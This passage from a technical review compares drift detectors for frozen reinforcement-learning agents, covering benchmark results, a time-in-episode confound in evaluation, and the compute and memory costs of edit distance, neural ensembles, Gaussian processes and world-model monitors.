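DEEDEE leads DEXTER by five points on noisy observations and by nine when the noise affects the state, but it trails by about three on fixed changes, which include a heavier body and an outside force. Part of that gap may be a copying error. For the body-mass changes in Reacher, Aljaafari and colleagues list DEXTER at 0.85 and 0.88, exactly its values for Pusher, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. With the lower values, DEXTER would lead by only about one point on fixed changes.

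Aljaafari and colleagues also say that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but PEDM scored higher in one of them, with 0.87 against DEEDEE's 0.82 on strong noise in Reacher.

DEEDEE needs a suitable $\sigma$, which Aljaafari and colleagues chose using 100 extra episodes. Choosing it for the highest AUROC would require examples of changed episodes, which an observer in the field rarely has. The other setting, $s$, makes no difference, because multiplying a feature by a constant does not affect how an isolation forest splits the data.

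Neither DEEDEE nor DEXTER compares one variable with another, so both would miss an agent reversing direction around a ring, because each coordinate on its own would still go through the same movements.

### A clock can look like a good detector

A detector's score can rise during an episode even if the environment hasn't changed. For example, a lunar lander's flight is easier to predict than its contact with the ground, so a monitor's prediction error may increase towards the end of every episode. If a test introduces a change midway and compares scores before and after it, this normal rise looks like successful detection.

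In the extreme case, a "detector" could simply output the number of the step. Every step after a change has a higher number than every step before it, so this clock would have a perfect AUROC in every episode. Pooling many episodes, with changes at random moments, would lower its score only to

$$\int_0^1 2t\,(2t-t^2)\,dt=\frac56\approx0.83.$$

Here $t$ is the time as a fraction of the episode, $2t$ is the density of changed steps at that time, and $2t-t^2$ is the share of unchanged steps that came earlier.

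Nasvytis and colleagues used before-and-after comparisons in which the change came at a random moment, and Aljaafari and colleagues followed their approach. With this design, the Pusher results look suspicious, because very different changes were almost equally easy to detect. Nine of DEEDEE's ten scores there lie between 0.83 and 0.85, whether the change was minor or severe, and whether it affected the arm's actions, its mass or the forces on it. Nine of DEXTER's ten lie between 0.84 and 0.88. The scores may therefore partly reflect the time within the episode. Scoring unchanged Pusher episodes would show whether they do.

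Mittag and colleagues ran this kind of check for OOD-RL-Bench. They took unchanged episodes and labelled the last two thirds of each as if a change had occurred. Lyapunov divergence, a detector that measures how quickly neighbouring traces move apart, had an AUROC of 0.81 on these imaginary changes. Mittag and colleagues repeated the check with 15 detectors for the ACTI study, and eight, including PEDM and ACTI itself, distinguished the two parts of unchanged episodes. DEXTER passed, although the study's six environments did not include Pusher. DEEDEE was not tested.

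Their solution is to give every changed episode an unchanged twin that starts from the same random seed. They compare the two episodes' scores at step 300, so any normal rise in the score affects both. In OOD-RL-Bench, this comparison lowered the average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54 for Lyapunov divergence and from 0.94 to 0.87 for PEDM.

It also affected ACTI. In a pilot with one policy and before-and-after comparisons, adding actions to the prediction seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies per environment, and twins instead of before-and-after comparisons, the gain was 0.01. The larger number of policies may explain part of the difference.

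A monitor in the field has no twin, but it can still compare each step with the same step of the baseline episodes, as ACTI does with $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$. At a medium strength of change, this shortened ACTI's detection delay by 16 steps compared with using a single average for all steps.

### Nine changes to a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench tests eight detectors in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state variables and four actions. Mittag and colleagues fitted every detector to 30 baseline traces from one frozen policy. They then ran 20 episodes for each of nine changes, with the change starting at step 166 of 500. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each change. "False alarms" is the share of unchanged steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of changed steps. The delay is measured at the detector's own threshold, and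 a delay of 334 steps means that the detector raised no alarm before the episode ended.

| Change | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sensor readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| All readings shift and spread out | State density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
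| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Engine command sticks | State density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements change only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Movements gradually become larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

Mittag and colleagues made the first five changes to the recorded readings after the episode was over, so the agent never reacted to them. The other four are faults that occurred during the flight, and the last three are drift in the dynamics.

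Detectors that check only whether each state looks normal cannot detect late readings, because each reading is a real state from a few steps earlier. PEDM can compare the readings with the recorded actions, but even its AUROC was only 0.70. A stuck engine, by contrast, soon moves the lander to unusual places. State density, which measures how common a state is in the baseline, detected this better than PEDM, but it does not identify the engine as the cause.

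PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.87, but also the longest average delay, at 272 steps. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of unchanged transitions, so even clearly elevated scores rarely crossed it. Time-series features, which summarise recent states by statistics such as their average and spread, had an average AUROC of 0.84 and a delay of 49 steps. When every movement became larger, their AUROC was 0.90 and they raised an alarm after 27 steps.

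PEDM's AUROC of 0.93 was also for a large change, with each movement 2.2 times its normal size. Its AUROC was 0.61 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.71 when they were 30% larger.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

Mittag and colleagues extended the benchmark for the ACTI study to 15 detectors and six environments: LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated walking or running robots, and a simplified version of the game Breakout. They trained and froze ten policies in each environment. Before running any detector, they set the strength of each change based on its measured effect on the traces, so that their choice could not favour one method.

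ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. A version that also checks for unusual combinations of state and action scored 0.957, and a version without actions scored 0.949. PEDM scored 0.917 and DEXTER 0.905. But these averages cover only the four changes that met the selection rules in every environment, and none of them directly changes the dynamics. Three alter only the recorded sensor readings, and the fourth is a stuck actuator.

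Changes to the dynamics met the rules in only three environments, where detection was usually harder. In the table, "ACTI without actions" predicts the next state from the current state alone.

| Environment | Change to movements | Time-series features (states) | DEXTER (states) | ACTI without actions (states) | PEDM (states and actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Sudden | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
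| LunarLander | Gradual | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Acrobot | Sudden | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Acrobot | Gradual | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Acrobot | Only after certain actions | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Breakout | Sudden | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Breakout | Gradual | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Breakout | Only after certain actions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Over the eight rows, ACTI without actions averaged 0.82, PEDM 0.75, DEXTER 0.71 and time-series features 0.68. Learning how one state leads to the next therefore seems to help detect drift, but no detector scored highest in every row. Ensemble disagreement, which ignores the actual next state, scored only 0.54 on the sudden change in LunarLander.

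Including the actions helped little, even for changes that occurred only after certain actions. In Breakout, ACTI scored 0.89 with actions and 0.90 without. Mittag and colleagues attribute the small benefit to the policies being nearly deterministic. If an agent almost always takes the same action in the same state, recording the action adds little information.

The actions would matter more after retraining, when the agent may choose different ones in familiar states. The benchmark does not test this, because it keeps the policy fixed in each comparison.

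The average detection delays in this study, 11.1 steps for ACTI and 12.5 for PEDM, should be read with caution because at these thresholds both methods also raised alarms on about 5% of unchanged steps. That rate is too high for running a machine, and random alarms at the same rate would first occur after about 20 steps on average.

Mittag and colleagues also tested a change in the reward alone. The scores of the detectors that use only states and actions stayed the same, while the AUROC of a CUSUM detector with access to the rewards rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew.

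### Where edit distance would fit

None of these four comparisons includes edit distance, so no result ranks Lee and Shim's method against PEDM, DEXTER or ACTI. Whole-episode comparisons like theirs avoid the clock problem because both groups contain complete episodes.

Adding edit distance to OOD-RL-Bench would take little programming. A new detector needs one function that learns from the baseline traces and another that scores every step. Lee and Shim's method scores whole episodes or pairs of episodes, but an adapted version could compare the last 20 states with the same 20 steps of each baseline trace.

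Turning LunarLander's states into symbols is the harder problem. Six of the eight variables are continuous, and the other two record whether each leg touches the ground. Ten bins for each continuous variable would give four million possible symbols, while 30 baseline traces of 500 steps contain at most 15,000 states. Many new states would match nothing in the baseline even if the environment had not changed. Running DTW on the original numbers would avoid this problem.

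## What trace comparison and learned models cost to run

Before a monitor can run, somebody has to collect baseline traces and may have to train a model on them. The monitor then needs computing time for every step or batch of episodes, and memory for what it stores. Lee and Shim call their method lightweight and contrast it with detectors that learn a model of the environment. Edit distance needs no training, but the work of comparing two traces grows with the square of their length, and a single test may compare thousands of pairs.

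### Baseline data and training

The amount of baseline data varies widely between experiments:

| Experiment | Baseline data | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| DEEDEE, DEXTER and PEDM, timing test on Pusher | 45 episodes of 100 steps | 4,500 |
| Edit distance in the maze | 1,000 short episodes | about 8,000 |
| OOD-RL-Bench | 30 episodes of up to 500 steps | up to 15,000 |
| Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network, as Zollicoffer and colleagues trained it | not given in episodes | 1,000,000 |

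A robot that takes ten steps per second needs 25 minutes to record 15,000 steps and about 28 hours to record a million. On a real robot, this recording time can matter more than computing time.

The researchers chose these amounts, and none of these experiments measured the least data each detector needs. Still, Mittag and colleagues trained PEDM on only 30 episodes, and it had the highest average AUROC of their eight detectors. So in small tasks, edit distance doesn't clearly need less data than learned models.

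Lee and Shim's detector has an advantage in training. The 16 neural networks they trained for CartPole were the agents, not the detector, so someone monitoring a frozen agent would not need to train them.

### One table for every pair of traces

The edit-distance table for traces of $m$ and $n$ states has $m \times n$ cells, and each cell takes a few operations to fill. Two maze paths of eight squares need 64 cells, so comparing 1,000 such episodes with the optimal path means filling 64,000 cells, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

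Two CartPole episodes of 500 steps need 250,000 cells. Comparing 100 recent episodes with 100 baseline episodes makes 10,000 pairs and 2.5 billion cells. Lee and Shim's CartPole procedure also compares the episodes within each set, which brings the total to 30,000 pairs and 7.5 billion cells. (They do not state how many CartPole episodes they used, so 100 is only an illustration.)

About a third of this work is unnecessary, because the distance between two episodes is the same in both directions and the distance from an episode to itself is zero. Each set of 100 episodes therefore has only 4,950 distinct pairs, which reduces the total to about 5 billion cells. The observer can also store the distances between baseline episodes and reuse them, so each later batch needs about 3.7 billion cells.

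Taken literally, the pseudocode would do far more work, because it makes a separate comparison from every state of the reference episode onwards. For two episodes of 500 steps, this takes

$$500^2+499^2+\dots+1^2\approx 42\text{ million}$$

cells, or 167 times as many as a single table. Filling in one table from the end backwards gives all these distances at once, because each cell then contains the distance between two remainders.

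Memory use is low. Each row of the table depends only on the row before it, so the program can discard older rows and keep about 1,000 numbers. The 100 baseline episodes contain 50,000 symbols, which fit into 100 kilobytes.

### Compared with an ensemble of networks

For comparison, take a model-based monitor with five small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 200 units. In CartPole, a network receives four state variables and the action, and predicts the next four state variables. One prediction from all five networks takes

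$$5\times(5\times200+200\times200+200\times4)=209{,}000$$

multiplications, each followed by an addition. Over the 50,000 steps of 100 recent episodes, that comes to about 10 billion multiply-adds, four times the number of cells in the comparison with the baseline.

Training adds to this computation. Suppose the networks go through 50,000 baseline steps 50 times, and each step takes about three times as much computation as in prediction, because training also computes the weight adjustments. Training then takes 1.6 trillion multiply-adds, as many as monitoring 15,000 episodes.

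Edit distance loses its advantage as episodes get longer. The table below is again based on 100 recent and 100 baseline episodes, and excludes training and comparisons within each set.

| Steps per episode | Cells for one pair | Cells for 10,000 pairs | Multiply-adds for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 640,000 | 167 million |
| 500 | 250,000 | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
| 2,000 | 4 million | 40 billion | 42 billion |
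| 5,000 | 25 million | 250 billion | 105 billion |

The ensemble does the same amount of computation for each new step, however long the episode is. With edit distance, each new step adds one row to each baseline episode's table, or $B \times n$ cells in total for $B$ baseline episodes of $n$ steps. This equals the ensemble's count per step when $B \times n = 209{,}000$, for example with 418 baseline episodes of 500 steps, or 100 episodes of 2,090 steps.

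A fourfold difference in operations does not show which monitor is faster, because running time also depends on the hardware and the program. A graphics card can do thousands of a network's multiplications at once, whereas each cell of an edit-distance table can be computed only after three of its neighbours. A program can compare different pairs of traces in parallel, but only if it is written that way. A simple loop in Python is often many times slower than the same loop in a compiled language.

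An ordinary computer could easily run either method for a single agent. At ten steps per second, edit distance would need to compute 500,000 cells per second, and the ensemble about 2 million multiply-adds per second. The difference would matter more when monitoring thousands of agents or running the monitor on a small chip inside a robot.

### Why exact edit distance stays quadratic

A much faster algorithm for exact edit distance probably does not exist. Backurs and Indyk (2014) proved in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time* that there is none if Boolean satisfiability is as hard as it seems.

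That problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether the $N$ true-or-false variables in a logical formula can be set so that the whole formula is true. Trying every setting takes about $2^N$ attempts. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that no algorithm can do substantially better for all such formulas, meaning that none solves them all in about $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero.

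The proof connects the two problems by turning a formula into two very long sequences. One sequence encodes every setting of half the variables, and the other encodes every setting of the rest. Each has a length of roughly $n = 2^{N/2}$, and their edit distance reveals whether some combination of settings makes the formula true. If an algorithm could find this distance in $n^{2-\delta}$ steps, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero, it would solve the formula in about

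$$\left(2^{N/2}\right)^{2-\delta}=2^{(1-\delta/2)N}$$

steps, which the hypothesis rules out.

The hypothesis is unproven, but according to *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends* (2015), decades of attempts had produced no edit-distance algorithm faster than about $n^2/\log^2 n$. Researchers have found similar barriers for the longest common subsequence and DTW, so switching to DTW similarity, Lee and Shim's most successful measure, would not avoid the problem.

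The barrier applies to exact distances between the most difficult pairs of very long sequences, so it matters less to a drift monitor than it may seem. It does not rule out programs that run 50 times faster on traces of 500 states, shortcuts for similar traces, or comparing fewer pairs.

### Ways to do less work

Using one fixed reference trace, as Lee and Shim do in the maze, reduces computation the most. Comparing 100 recent episodes of 500 steps with a single reference means computing 25 million cells instead of 2.5 billion. However, opposite changes in the environment can cancel out.

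Another option is to compare a random sample of pairs. Comparing a tenth of the pairs takes a tenth of the work, but the loss of accuracy depends on the test. The loss is usually small if the observer tracks only the average distance between recent and baseline episodes. Most of the chance variation in this average usually comes from unusual episodes, and comparing one unusual episode with 100 others instead of ten does little to reduce it.

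Lee and Shim's CartPole test compares the average distance between episodes from different sets with the average distance between episodes in the same set. An unusual episode raises both averages, so its effect largely cancels. The remaining variation is specific to individual pairs and shrinks only as the number of pairs grows. If nothing has changed, using a tenth of the pairs makes this variation about three times as large ($\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$), even if every episode appears equally often. The test would then miss small changes that the full comparison would detect.

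A banded algorithm computes only the cells near the diagonal of the table. Moving $k$ cells away from the diagonal takes at least $k$ insertions or deletions, so if the distance is at most $k$, cells farther away cannot affect the result. With $k=20$, two traces of 500 states need about 20,000 cells instead of 250,000. If the result exceeds 20, the program has to run again with a wider band.

Banding works best when traces are very similar. In Lee and Shim's gravity tests, the average Levenshtein distance was about 250 at the lowest setting. For two traces of 500 states, a band extending 250 cells on each side of the diagonal would still cover three quarters of the table.

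Bit-parallel algorithms speed up the Levenshtein calculation. Neighbouring cells in a Levenshtein table never differ by more than 1, so a program can store the differences as bits and process 64 cells at once in a machine word. For two traces of length 500, each column fits into eight words, and the whole table takes 4,000 word updates instead of 250,000 cell updates. Each word update takes more instructions than a cell update, so the speedup is less than 64-fold. The method doesn't work for DTW on continuous states, because neighbouring cells can differ by any amount.

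Approximate distances are even faster to compute in theory. *Sublinear-Time Algorithms for Computing & Embedding Gap Edit Distance* (2020) studies tests that decide whether a distance is small or large without reading both sequences in full. It also describes earlier algorithms that run in nearly linear time and estimate the distance to within a constant factor. Estimates that rough are poorly suited to detecting slight drift, though they may be good enough for finding plagiarised documents. Lee and Shim's average Levenshtein distance within each set differs by only 2.5% between gravities of 3.0 and 3.2, so even a 10% error could hide the difference.

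*Approximation Schemes for Edit Distance and LCS in Quasi-Strongly Subquadratic Time* (2026) gives approximation schemes for this problem, whose error the user can make as small as desired. Such results describe how running time grows for very long sequences. For traces of a few hundred states, an exact bit-parallel program is probably more practical.

### Counting transitions

A table of transition counts needs far less computation than any of these methods. After each step, the monitor adds one to the count for the observed state, action and next state. For 100 episodes of 500 steps, that is 50,000 updates, compared with 2.5 billion cells for edit distance. If the observer knows which change to look for, CUSUM adds one table lookup and one addition per step, and can raise an alarm during an episode.

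The table is also small, even for binned CartPole states. The program only has to store transitions that occur, and 50,000 baseline steps can produce at most 50,000 different ones.

Counting transitions is a better way to save compute than edit distance wherever states recur often enough. Edit distance is more attractive where transitions are too varied to count, though fine bins cause problems for it too.

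### DEEDEE's 600-fold saving

Aljaafari and colleagues are among the few to publish running times. They claim that DEEDEE cuts computation about 600-fold, in both arithmetic operations and elapsed time. They support this by comparing training times on 45 Pusher episodes of 100 steps, averaged over 15 experiments. The comparison includes two general change-point detectors from statistics, OCD and Chan's method.

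| Detector | Training time | Multiple of DEEDEE's time |
|---|---|---|
| DEEDEE | 2.17 seconds | 1 |
| PEDM | 4 minutes | 111 |
| Chan's method | 6 minutes | 166 |
| OCD | 15 minutes | 415 |
| DEXTER | 20 minutes | 553 |

The factor of 600 therefore comes from comparing DEEDEE with DEXTER, with DEEDEE's time rounded down to two seconds. DEEDEE was about 110 times as fast as PEDM, the neural-network ensemble. Aljaafari and colleagues give no operation counts to support the other half of the claim.

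Much of the difference between DEEDEE and DEXTER probably comes from DEEDEE calculating 397 times fewer statistics. Although DEXTER trains no neural networks, it also took five times as long as PEDM, so avoiding a learned model of the environment does not guarantee a fast detector.

The hardware may have affected the comparison. All the experiments used an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080, a graphics card that can speed up PEDM's networks. The isolation forests in DEEDEE and DEXTER usually run on the main processor, and Aljaafari and colleagues do not say which processor they used.

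Training time also matters less than it seems, because a monitor for a frozen agent trains once and may then run for months. Aljaafari and colleagues did not time the scoring of new steps, but they show that the work of calculating DEEDEE's statistics grows in proportion to the number of steps and variables. The isolation forests add a fixed amount of work per step. With 100 trees of eight levels each, a common setting, scoring CartPole's four variables would take about 3,200 comparisons, far fewer than the illustrative ensemble's 209,000 multiply-adds.

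### Predicting the agent's actions

Lee and Shim argue that existing methods often require a lot of computing, citing a detector based on a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process predicts a value from earlier examples, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new case. Fang and Zdun's *Detecting Environment Drift in Reinforcement Learning Using a Gaussian Process* (2024) uses one to predict the agent's actions. Their method, GPAction, monitors the average squared difference between predicted and actual actions, and a rise in this error indicates drift.

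Errors in predicting an agent's actions can reveal environment drift even when its policy is frozen and responds to each state as it always has. If drift takes the agent into states that are rare in the baseline, the predictions there will be poor. A predictor that also receives the next state could detect drift more directly, because drift would change the usual results of actions. In either case, retraining the agent could also raise the prediction error.

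Fang and Zdun tested GPAction in four environments with continuous actions and report that it outperformed three other detectors. They also found that errors in predicting actions separated normal from changed conditions better than a Gaussian process that predicted states did.

The computation and memory a Gaussian process needs grow quickly with the amount of baseline data. Exact training on $n$ examples takes about $n^3/3$ operations and requires storing a table of $n^2$ numbers. For 1,000 examples, that is about 330 million operations and 8 megabytes. For 15,000, the size of OOD-RL-Bench's baseline, it is about 1.1 trillion operations and 1.8 gigabytes. Each new prediction requires comparing the current case with all 15,000 examples. Approximate versions need less computation and memory because they summarise the data with a smaller set of points.

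### Agents that already have a world model

Monitoring takes much less computation if the agent already predicts its surroundings. Zollicoffer and colleagues use the world model inside DreamerV2. The agent already needs the model's image codes and history to choose its actions, so the monitor can reuse them without extra computation.

The monitor must also predict the code from the history alone, and again from the image with an empty history. The prediction from an empty history without an image never changes, so the monitor can compute it once for the whole run. The monitor then compares these predictions using three Kullback–Leibler divergences. In standard DreamerV2, the code has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so each divergence is a sum of 1,024 terms, which takes very little computation compared with processing the image.

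In tests by Zollicoffer and colleagues, this monitor ran about 512 times as fast as the Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network on Atari games and about 1,340 times as fast on simulated robots. They attribute the gap to the older method's computing separate scores and CUSUMs for every feature of an observation. The agents worked from images, which have many features, so the older method would probably compare better on a task like CartPole, which has only four state variables. The researchers do not report the time per step.

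An outside observer gets this saving only if the agent's owner shares the world model or runs the monitor. Otherwise the observer has to train a world model from recorded images and actions and run it alongside the agent, which would make this one of the most compute-intensive monitors discussed here.
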